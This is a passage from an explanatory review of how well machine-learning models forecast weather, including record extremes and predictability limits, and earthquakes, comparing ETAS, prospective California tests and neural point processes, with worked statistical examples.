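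The network given the least information, only the slow variables at long time steps, forecast those variables best. The network given every variable at the shortest step did about seven times worse. Its errors grew at the same rate as in the true system, while the slow-variable network's errors grew about one eighth as fast. By the horizon formula, the slower growth makes a forecast last about eight times as long from the same starting error.

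Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model from 2023. Its developers released four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, for forecasters to combine so that each forecast takes as few steps as possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each network on its own and measured how long the forecast pattern of departures from normal weather kept a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real one, a common threshold for a useful forecast. The 24-hour network met this threshold for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days.

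The Pangu-Weather result has another possible cause. The 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each run of the 24-hour one, and every run adds some error, whatever the training data contain. The 1-hour forecasts also developed more fine detail than ERA5 has, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge is a sign of a model going wrong. The toy system gives cleaner evidence, because they could add or remove the fast variables while keeping the step the same. With the fast variables missing, even the shortest step did not restore the rapid error growth. The explanation is convincing for the toy system and likely for the atmosphere, but it is still unclear how much of the real models' skill it accounts for.

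Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing them magnifies every tiny error. When the researchers ran the toy system's equations backwards, the calculation blew up. But a network trained on ERA5 made useful "forecasts" 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In the toy system, networks trained on coarse data could also run backwards, but networks given all the variables at the shortest time step blew up as the equations did. Coarse data thus describe a smoother system that is easier to forecast in either direction.

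### The missing butterfly effect

People often use "butterfly effect" for chaos in general, but meteorologists also use it for a more specific property of systems with many scales. In these systems, smaller starting errors grow faster because they occur in the smallest features, which change most quickly. Each further improvement in the starting state therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and none can extend it past the intrinsic limit that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried to estimate.

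Learned models are chaotic but lack this effect. Tobias Selz and George Craig first showed this for Pangu-Weather in 2023. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in networks trained on ERA5 and on the output of a simple climate model, including networks that generate ensembles. The smallest starting errors grew by several orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, while in the learned models small and large errors grew at the same steady exponential rate.

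GraphCast's errors double about once a day. At that rate, cutting the starting error tenfold would always extend the forecast by about 3.3 days, so enough cuts would extend it indefinitely. The real atmosphere almost certainly does not behave this way. A learned model can therefore be the best available forecaster but a poor tool for finding out how far ahead anyone can forecast.

One suggested cause is that networks trained to minimise squared error tend to blur small features. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue against this because their toy networks minimised squared error and still showed something close to the butterfly effect when given all the data, while ensemble models that blur very little, such as GenCast, lack it. They regard the absence of the butterfly effect as an advantage for forecasting next week's weather. They are more worried about learned climate models, which are often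 trained on output averaged over 100 km or a whole day and may lose physics that matters over decades.

### A claim of forecasts beyond 30 days

The two-week limit on weather prediction goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled in about five days. Later estimates with better models mostly fall between two and three weeks. In a study first circulated in 2025, Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere is predictable for more than 30 days.

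They began with 732 GraphCast forecasts started from ERA5 data, two a day through 2020. Because they already knew what weather had followed, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the forecast error. They changed the numbers to reduce the error and repeated this many times, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer ones. This lowered the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for every start date. For 61 dates they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts kept a correlation of at least 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than chance until day 33.

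The changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual uncertainty in it. Vonich and Hakim therefore conclude that a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states close to the measured ones. Because the forecasts track real weather and not another run of the same model, Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is at least this predictable at large scales.

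Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to the weather they were trying to forecast. That state contains millions of adjustable numbers, and some of the improvement may come from settings that cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When they ran Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *30-day forecast?*, Voosen (2025) reported for *Science* that experts also doubted that the adjusted states reflect the true atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that the average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date.

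Their later work considerably weakens the claim. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model, using a correction of about 180,000 numbers for each of 36 start dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Because changing the model fits the weather nearly as well as changing the starting state, a good fit can't show that the new starting state is closer to the truth. Using a separate model correction for each day of the forecast cut the error by 87%, but that improvement isn't evidence about the atmosphere either.

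Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The resulting starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. These figures are probably a better guide to how much a more accurate starting state would help, though errors that the two models share could still inflate them. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit. They also have no method for finding such starting states before the weather happens, so the claim remains untested on forecasts made in advance.

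### Record-breaking weather

A learned model is trained only on the weather of the past few decades, so it may be less reliable in conditions outside that range. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 45 degrees just as they do at 35, but the patterns a network learns may not.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, on every heat, cold and wind record in 2018 and 2020. They defined a record as a value beyond the ERA5 extreme from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Counting each grid cell and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

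The learned models were mostly better than HRES over all cases, but HRES was better on the records at almost every lead time, with the widest gap for short forecasts. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate. Sebastian Engelke, a coauthor, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) press release (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

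All three learned models, like HRES, give a single value for each place and time, but the values mean different things. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a town, with winds of 100 km/h, or to miss it, leaving 20 km/h. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 60 km/h, even though that wind will not occur. A network trained on squared error learns to forecast averages like this. HRES is a single run of the physics, so it shows the storm either hitting or missing. Its error will be larger on average, but it can produce a wind of 100 km/h, which a forecast of the average can't.

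### Why scoring only the extremes misleads

Zhang and colleagues chose the cases by what turned out to happen, and this choice makes even an ideal average forecast look biased. In an invented example, daily temperatures at some place differ from normal by a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the best possible forecast has an R² of 0.8. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, then

average forecast, among days with outcome y = R² × y

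where y is the departure from normal. Among days that turned out 15 degrees above normal, the ideal forecast averaged only 12. Among days that reached 20 degrees above, it averaged 16. The shortfall grows in proportion to the extremity of the day, the very pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. Yet the forecast has no flaw, since on days when it says 12 degrees above normal, the outcome averages 12. A day that reached 15 usually got there partly through luck that nobody could have foreseen, and picking out such days afterwards picks out the luck.

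Statisticians call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who knows that only disasters will be scored can improve the score by exaggerating every forecast. In the example, multiplying every forecast by 1.25 would remove the shortfall on extreme days but make the forecasts worse overall.

Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both use this argument against the claim that learned models cannot extrapolate. It explains why the learned models' errors grow with the margin, but it explains less well why HRES did better. In the example, suppose that the physics forecast is one run drawn at random from the possible futures. On days that reached 15 degrees above normal, it would also average 12, and its typical error would be larger than the average forecast's. So selecting the extremes doesn't by itself give a perfect single run an advantage. Wessel and colleagues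 found that HRES was above the average of the physics ensemble in more than 80% of record-hot cases, whereas a random run would be above it about half the time. Some other difference must contribute, perhaps HRES's finer grid.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and also repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. HRES still performed better.

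For temperature, much of the disagreement depends on which dataset counts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the learned models against ERA5, which they were trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's own operational estimates, which its forecasts start from. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead, scoring all the models against each dataset in turn. On heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational estimates. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore looks fragile for temperature but fairly solid for wind.

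*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical recalibration to HRES and the three learned models, turning each single-value forecast into a probability distribution so that muted peaks no longer count against it. After recalibration, the learned forecasts often carried more information about extremes than HRES did. But the recalibration uses the same data as the test, so a forecaster working in real time would do somewhat worse.

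### Learned ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

An ensemble avoids much of the problem, because some of its members can forecast a record even when their average is moderate. Fixing the threshold in advance and scoring every case, including those in which no record fell, can also avoid the forecaster's dilemma. One suitable score is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. It penalises false alarms as well as misses.

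Scored this way, Wessel and colleagues' learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on record heat in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better and WeatherGen's was 21% better, while statistically correcting the physics ensemble improved its score by 14%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

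The advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of either learned ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Many of these misses may occur because a station can be much hotter than the average of the grid cell around it.

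Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including a lightweight version of GenCast, on weather from 2022. They used a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were only 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four were 16–19% better at two days, but the lightweight GenCast was 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three were worse than the physics ensemble on winds far beyond the old record. Strong winds depend more on small features than temperature does, which may be why they are harder to forecast for models trained on coarse data.

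Much of the advantage on heat came from fewer false alarms. In WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record was broken, and the model was hardly better than the physics ensemble at forecasting the records that did occur. Fewer false alarms are useful, since people stop heeding warnings that usually prove wrong, but they are not evidence that the model foresees unprecedented heat. The evidence is stronger for cold, where WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half that of the physics ensemble on the records broken by the widest margins.

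The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a more direct test of extrapolation. The Chicago-led team removed the strongest hurricanes from a network's training data and retrained it, and it could not then forecast storms of that strength. This doesn't conflict with the results on records. A heatwave that breaks London's record may resemble an earlier one in Spain, which a model trained on global data can learn from, whereas a storm stronger than any in the training data has no such precedent.

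Both October studies cover a single year, and the rarest events are too few to support a firm conclusion. Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases in 2022 where heat beat the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. They counted each grid cell and time separately, so some of those cases may belong to the same heatwave.

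## Earthquake forecasts: the odds for the coming day or week

Unlike weather forecasters, who can measure the air itself, seismologists cannot measure the stress along a fault many kilometres underground, so they work mostly from the catalogue, a list of past earthquakes with their times, places and sizes. The catalogue is enough for an earthquake forecast, which states the probability or expected number of earthquakes in an area and period, such as "a 3% chance of magnitude 5 or more in this county this week". It has not been enough for earthquake prediction, which means naming the time, place and size of a particular earthquake in advance. One week's outcome can hardly show a forecast to be right or wrong, so researchers have to judge many forecasts together.

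Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, reported in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They note that many studies report warning signals before large earthquakes, but rely heavily on earthquakes that had already happened. Seismologists turned to probabilities because they had no method that works in advance.

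### Two regularities in the catalogue

Aftershocks become rarer in a regular way. In 1894 the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori noticed that their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. Tokuji Utsu later generalised his formula, now called the Omori–Utsu law:

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

Here n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day, t days after the main earthquake. K sets how many aftershocks the earthquake produces, c is a short delay, and p is usually close to 1. With p = 1, aftershocks are about ten times as frequent after one day as after ten days, and about a hundred times as frequent as after a hundred days. Because the rate falls this slowly, a large earthquake can raise the odds of further ones for months or years.

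Small earthquakes also outnumber large ones by a steady ratio, which the Gutenberg–Richter law expresses as

log₁₀ N = a − b m

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually near 1, which means ten times fewer earthquakes for each step up in magnitude. (Each step also means about 32 times more energy.) During the California test, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred in the region. With b = 1, about 0.6 of them should have reached 6.95, and one did.

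The ratio differs somewhat between places. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes two California models that use b = 1 for most of the state but 1.72 for the Geysers, a geothermal area in the north. At that value, earthquakes become about 50 times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The law also applies only to large numbers of earthquakes. It gives the share that will be large but doesn't help predict which ones.

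### Building the ETAS model

The standard forecasting model, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, combines the two laws. Its name is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, because earthquakes trigger other earthquakes much as infected people infect others. In its simplest form, which ignores location, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K · 10^(α(mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

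The background rate μ covers earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. The sum adds an Omori–Utsu decay for each past earthquake in the catalogue, starting at that earthquake's time tᵢ. The power of ten makes larger earthquakes trigger more earthquakes. M₀ is the smallest magnitude that the model counts.

To see how the terms add up, suppose M₀ is 4, the background rate is 0.1 earthquakes a day, and the other constants are K = 0.02, α = 1, c = 0.1 days and p = 1. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck ten days ago, and a magnitude 5 has just followed. The forecast for the next 24 hours is the sum of the expected background earthquakes and the aftershocks expected from each of these two earthquakes.

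- The background contributes 0.1.
- The magnitude 6 contributes 0.02 × 100 × ln(11.1/10.1), or about 0.19. The logarithm comes from adding up the decaying rate over the day.
- The magnitude 5 contributes 0.02 × 10 × ln(1.1/0.1), or about 0.48. It is much smaller, but it has only just happened.

The total is 0.77 earthquakes, nearly eight times the background. If earthquakes arrived independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.77), or 54%. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, one in a hundred of these earthquakes will reach magnitude 6, so the chance of another that large is about 0.8%, compared with 0.1% on an ordinary day. This is typical of earthquake forecasts, in which a damaging earthquake becomes much more likely than usual but remains unlikely.

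The full model adds location, so that each past earthquake raises the rate most nearby, and a large one raises it over a wider area. Earthquakes during the forecast day can also trigger others, so forecasters simulate the day thousands of times, letting each simulated earthquake produce its own aftershocks.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) uses a version with nine parameters. These are difficult to fit because nobody observes which earthquake triggered which. The usual algorithm uses the current parameters to calculate the probability that each earthquake came from the background or from each earlier earthquake, refits the parameters using those probabilities, and repeats.

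ETAS has no equations for stress or friction. It is closer to a learned model with a very rigid form that researchers took from decades of earthquake catalogues. Parts of that form are known to be wrong. In the model, an earthquake can only raise the rate of others, but a real one can also relieve stress on nearby rock. The usual version spreads aftershocks in a circle, while real ones often line up along a fault. The model's background rate also never changes.

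### Eleven years of forecasts made in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, ran the California test from August 2007 to August 2018. The test was prospective and unusually strict. Research groups handed their code to a testing centre, which ran it automatically every day. Each forecast started at midnight and used only earthquakes up to that moment. It gave the expected number of earthquakes in each small magnitude range for each of 7,682 map squares, about 10 km across. In total, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts.

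Most of the models were versions of ETAS or built from similar parts. The main alternative was STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability), which estimates separate parameters for each cluster of earthquakes as it grows. The results below are for the 21 models, out of 27, that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

Bayona and colleagues first compared the total number of earthquakes each model forecast with the number that occurred. One ETAS version forecast 678 earthquakes over its eleven years, and 579 occurred. If earthquakes were independent of each other, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The 95% range for this forecast would then be about 627 to 729, and the model would fail. Only 2 of the 21 models passed this check. But earthquakes are not independent, since one large shock can add dozens to the count. Bayona and colleagues therefore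 repeated the check with a negative binomial distribution, which can have a larger variance, and estimated the variance from California's historical record. This time, 20 of the 21 models passed.

The second check is fairer but easy to pass, and one model passed with a total about 44% off. Nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the observed total without any parameter updates during the test, which is a better sign of skill. STEPJAVA, a later version of STEP, forecast 254 earthquakes over eight years, and 246 occurred.

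The models did nearly as well on magnitudes, where 20 of the 21 agreed with the observations, but less well on locations, where 15 agreed. The original STEP put too much of the probability into a few squares, and the oldest ETAS version spread it too widely. A later ETAS version differed only in having less smoothing, and its forecasts were significantly better.

### Which models beat a forecast that never changes

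Passing these checks doesn't show that a daily forecast is worth making. To test whether it is, Bayona and colleagues compared each model with a baseline called HKJ, a map of long-term earthquake rates that stays the same every day. HKJ had done better than other unchanging forecasts for California over 15 years, so it is a strong baseline of its kind.

Their score is the information gain, the average difference in log-likelihood between a model and HKJ per map square that had an earthquake. A gain of 1 means that, for each such square, the model gave what happened about 2.7 times (e¹) the probability HKJ did. Models joined and left during the test, so the comparison covers six separate periods.

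| Period | Earthquakes | Best daily model | Information gain | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and ETAS, level | 5.85 | 350 |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | 81 | STEPJAVA | 2.12 | 8 |
| Jul – Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | 131 | ETAS averaged with a smoothing model | 4.16 | 64 |
| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a changing background | 1.91 | 7 |

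STEPJAVA covered a smaller region, which contained 72 of the 81 earthquakes in its period. The gain in the fourth row was not statistically significant. Some daily models were worse than no daily model. One smoothing model had a negative gain in at least three of the periods, and Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of its code.

The gains were largest in the two periods that contained the strongest earthquakes, a magnitude 7.2 in 2010 and a magnitude 6.8 in 2014. This would be expected if most of the skill lies in forecasting aftershocks, because a daily model takes into account a large earthquake that has just happened and HKJ does not. *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity*, a separate study of forecasts for 2013 to 2017, found that the two models performed very similarly.

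A swarm near the town of Brawley in August 2012 dominated the fourth period. A swarm is a burst of earthquakes without a single main shock, and this one had nine of magnitude 3.95 or more on its first day. Swarms may come from fluids moving through the rock, which a catalogue doesn't record, and the Omori–Utsu law doesn't describe how swarms develop.

### The days that matter most

Bayona and colleagues examined four earthquake sequences, including the Brawley swarm, and found that every model forecast too few earthquakes on the day each sequence began. This is nearly unavoidable for a forecast issued at midnight. Unless the area is already active, the model gives a large earthquake later that day a very low probability, so it also leaves out the aftershocks of the first hours.

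The models usually recovered quickly afterwards. In the two weeks after three of the four earthquakes, more than 80% of the models agreed with the daily counts. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, however, the models kept forecasting too few aftershocks for the first two days. Four years later, the magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake produced no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more. Most of the models assume the same average aftershock productivity across the whole state, but earthquakes of similar size can differ widely in how many aftershocks they trigger. STEP estimates productivity for each sequence but still forecast too few aftershocks at El Mayor–Cucapah, which suggests that the early data may not be enough to correct the average in time.

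Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States issue forecasts from these models and have met the same difficulty. New Zealand's ETAS and STEP models forecast too many earthquakes after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016. Italy's models forecast too few in the sequence that began at Amatrice that year, probably because seismometers miss many small earthquakes in the first days after a big one, when the records overlap. The Italian forecasters corrected for this with a simple adjustment.

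There is little evidence on forecasts of larger earthquakes. The six remaining models in the test forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and there were 7 of these from 2013 to 2016 and 6 from 2016 to 2018, according to the paper's supplementary material. The Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1 would give about 17 for the two periods combined, so a total of 13 is not surprising, but it is a very small sample for ranking six models, and one or two earthquakes can reverse the order. The 597 smaller earthquakes also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many belong to the same few sequences. In the second period, 214 earthquakes fell in only 89 squares.

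Adding information about faults appears to improve the forecasts a little. UCERF3-ETAS, a model of the US Geological Survey, combines ETAS with a long-term model of how faults rupture and rebuild stress. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran it over the same decade, simulating each day 100,000 times based on the earthquakes before that day. It beat the older models in most periods, but during swarms it did no better, and sometimes worse, than more flexible models. They ran the forecasts after the earthquakes had happened, so their results are weaker evidence than the original test.

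### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has a handful of parameters, while modern catalogues contain hundreds of thousands of earthquakes. This looks like a good opening for machine learning. A neural point process keeps the basic idea of ETAS, a rate that depends on the history, but a neural network replaces the fixed formula. Modellers compare such models by their log-likelihood, which for the timing of earthquakes is

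Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The first term rewards a model for giving a high rate at the times when earthquakes occurred. The second subtracts the total number of earthquakes the model forecast, so it can't score well by giving a high rate all the time.

A 2021 paper by Ricky Chen, Brandon Amos and Maximilian Nickel introduced a benchmark for these models, using earthquakes in Japan from 1990 to 2020, and several later papers adopted it. Stockman and colleagues, seismologists and statisticians at the University of Bristol, found serious faults in the benchmark.

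The benchmark splits the record into month-long segments and assigns them in turn to training, validation and testing. A model may therefore train on the weeks right after a test segment. If a large earthquake struck at the end of that segment, its aftershocks are in the training data, so the model has trained on evidence of the event it is supposed to forecast. This problem, which statisticians call data leakage, raises scores above what is possible in real forecasting, when next month's catalogue is not yet available.

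The benchmark also leaves out November 2010 to December 2011, because its creators considered the sequences in those months to be outliers and too long. Those months include the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, and its aftershocks. This is the case a Japanese forecasting service would most need to get right, and probably the hardest one for the models. The comparisons were also weak, because the papers that used the benchmark tested neural models against each other or against models of time alone or space alone, and none included a version of ETAS that uses locations.

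Stockman and colleagues built a replacement from California catalogues covering 1971 to 2021, some of which go down to magnitude 0.6. They always trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. They ran five neural models that had done well on earthquakes in earlier papers, and none did better than ETAS overall.

Three of the models give a likelihood for the earthquakes that occurred. Their scores for timing were close to those of ETAS, and in a few cases slightly better, but ETAS scored better on location on every dataset. The other two models generate sequences of earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues simulated each day of the test years 10,000 times and checked whether the real number of earthquakes fell within the simulated range. On the catalogue that the US Geological Survey uses for its own forecasts, ETAS passed this check on 95.8% of days and the two neural models on about 86%.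 On a detailed catalogue of the San Jacinto fault zone, ETAS passed on 88.3% of days, and the neural models on 69.3% and 0.5%.

The neural models were weakest during large sequences and strongest in quiet periods, where they could follow slow changes that the constant background rate in ETAS misses. Much of the weakness comes from their inputs. None of the five received the magnitudes of past earthquakes, although a magnitude 7 triggers far more aftershocks than a magnitude 4. Two of them also looked back over as few as 20 earthquakes, while ETAS sums over the whole catalogue. The result shows that these networks' flexibility could not make up for having less information than ETAS, but not that neural networks are unsuited to the task. Two earlier neural models that included magnitudes but left out locations did moderately better than a version of ETAS without locations.

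Speed may be a separate advantage of machine learning. The British Geological Survey's *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* (2025) describes models, trained on earthquakes from five countries, that forecast the number and location of aftershocks almost immediately, while current methods can take hours or days. But speed depends on the type of network, and three of the models that Stockman and colleagues tested generated sequences too slowly for the daily simulations.

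### A network that starts from ETAS

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a network the two laws instead of leaving it to learn them from data. Their model, Fusion, first fits ETAS to the catalogue. For any moment after the latest earthquake, ETAS gives the number of earthquakes expected by then. Fusion combines this number with a recurrent network's summary of the last 20 earthquakes to make its own estimate of the rate. The network can depart from the ETAS figure where the data support it.

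Xiong and colleagues also let the model use earthquakes much smaller than those it had to forecast, which were always of magnitude 3 or more. They tested it on the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy, training on the earlier part and scoring its forecasts on the later part. When the input included the small earthquakes, Fusion forecast the timing of the targets better than both ETAS and a purely neural model. It also had the best timing scores on the five California catalogues from EarthquakeNPP when its input included the smallest earthquakes in each.

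The Fusion results are the best evidence so far that a learned component can improve on ETAS, but they don't come from a prospective test. Fusion also forecasts only times and magnitudes, not locations, which is where the neural models in EarthquakeNPP did worst against ETAS. Recent history helped the network forecast when the next earthquake would come, but for magnitudes it had no consistent advantage over the plain Gutenberg–Richter law.

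### Busy weeks in the Tian Shan

California has unusually many seismometers and earthquakes. In regions with fewer, comparisons between models can depend on a few events. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) found this when it revisited an earlier study by the same author. In that study, Alim trained a network to forecast the weekly number of earthquakes in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia, and reported that it beat a simple linear model. In the new version he counted only earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, the level above which the catalogue is complete, and scored the forecasts for every week in each of the map's 17 active cells, which are about 300 km across.

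The network still beat the linear model, by 6.6% on Poisson deviance, a standard error score for counts. But the linear model could not account for some cells being permanently more active than others. When Alim gave it one extra constant per cell, the network's advantage fell to 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

Alim then traced the 3.4% to a single cell-week out of the 4,420 scored. One cell had recorded no earthquakes from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's constant for it had dropped towards minus infinity, and the model's forecast there was the smallest number the program allowed, 10⁻⁹. In April 2020 two earthquakes struck that cell in one week. The deviance for a count y and a forecast μ is 2[y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)], which is 81.7 for this week, compared with an average below 0.5 for a cell-week that year. Without that week, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.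 The network was level with ETAS, with a difference of 0.11%.

A more solid finding is that ETAS, with a Poisson distribution around each forecast, predicted too few busy weeks, meaning weeks in which one cell has three or more earthquakes. The expected number in a test period of 144 weeks was 0.72, but there were six. If the forecasts were right, the chance of a gap that large would be about one in 10,000.

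The average rate was fine, since ETAS forecast 124 earthquakes in total and 121 occurred. The trouble is the Poisson assumption, which also failed in California. It would be correct if ETAS knew the true rate for each week. But the true rate also depends on things that ETAS has no data on, and on aftershocks triggered within the week itself. Some weeks are therefore much busier than the forecast and many are a little quieter. A negative binomial distribution allows for this with one more number, the dispersion α:

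variance = μ + α μ²

When α = 0, the negative binomial distribution is the Poisson distribution. Suppose the forecast is an average of 0.2 earthquakes. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of three or more is 0.11%. With α = 5, the average stays the same but the variance doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of three or more rises to 1.6%, about 14 times as high.

Alim fitted a single α to the training years and applied it to every ETAS forecast. This raised the expected number of busy weeks from 0.72 to 4.45, which is consistent with the six that occurred. The network estimated a separate α for every cell and week but did no better than the single α. Simulating the aftershocks within each week also gave about the right number of busy weeks (5.47), but it forecast 152 earthquakes in total, a quarter too many.

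He then froze the code and ran a blind test. He fitted the models to data up to the end of 2023 and used them to forecast January 2024 to September 2026, a period whose data he had not downloaded. The earthquakes had already happened, so the test wasn't strictly prospective, but they couldn't have influenced any choice in the analysis. Seven cell-weeks were busy. The expected number was 0.39 under ETAS with a Poisson distribution and 4.16 with the dispersion fix, which is again close enough to the observed number to be consistent with it.

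The blind period also included a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 22 January 2024. One cell had 45 earthquakes in one week as a result, when the most in any training week had been 22. The linear models had to extrapolate, and because they multiply effects together, their forecasts were far too high. One forecast 9,957 earthquakes for one cell in one week, and the version with cell constants forecast 685. The network never forecast more than 2.1, so it had about half the deviance of the linear model with cell constants. Alim had predicted in writing that the two would be within 3% of each other.

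ETAS, by contrast, forecast too few earthquakes. For the week after the 45 earthquakes it forecast 0.076, and eight occurred. Alim had fitted it separately to each cell, and this cell had only 30 earthquakes in 14 years, none above magnitude 6.1. The fitted aftershock decay was implausibly fast, with p at 3, the highest value he allowed. Versions of ETAS fitted to a whole region, as in California, have far more sequences from which to estimate the decay. From May 2024 on, when the sequence had mostly died down, ETAS had the lowest deviance of all the models, 0.305, and the highest was 0.323.

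## Earthquake prediction: the search for warning signs of one large event

ETAS gives higher odds of a large earthquake when others have just struck nearby, but the odds it gives on the day before most large earthquakes are low. To predict a particular earthquake, seismologists would need a sign that appears shortly before large earthquakes and seldom at other times. They have looked for half a century without finding one that works in advance. Machine learning is the latest tool in the search, and it does very well on small artificial faults in the laboratory.

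### Why one fault is hard to learn from

A fault slips when the stress along it overcomes friction. Large earthquakes often begin 10 to 40 km underground, and the deepest borehole reaches only about 12 km, so seismologists must infer stress and friction from small earthquakes and movements of the ground surface. In their 2026 study, *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog*, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues add that the roughness of the fault, the rock around it and any fluids inside it also matter and are poorly known.

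The record of past ruptures is short as well. Seismologists hoped to overcome this at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 21.8 years, which would put the next one in 1988. According to *Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning* (2020), seismologists expected it between 1988 and 1993 and had a network of instruments in place to record it, but it did not come until 2004.

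Five gaps can't support a window that narrow. Their standard deviation is 7.2 years, and if gaps follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next one is

21.8 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5) years

or roughly 0 to 44 years. The earthquake could have come at any time from 1966 to 2010, so 2004 was no surprise, but a forecast that wide is of little use. Parkfield is also a generous case. Many large faults rupture once in a century or less often, and seismometers have existed for not much longer than that, so the instrumental record of a typical fault contains one large rupture or none.

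### Whether the final size is settled at the start

To predict a large earthquake, a warning sign would have to show reliably that a fault was about to slip and that the slip would grow large. Nearly all slips are small, and seismologists disagree about whether information about a slip's final size exists before the rupture, or even in its first moments.

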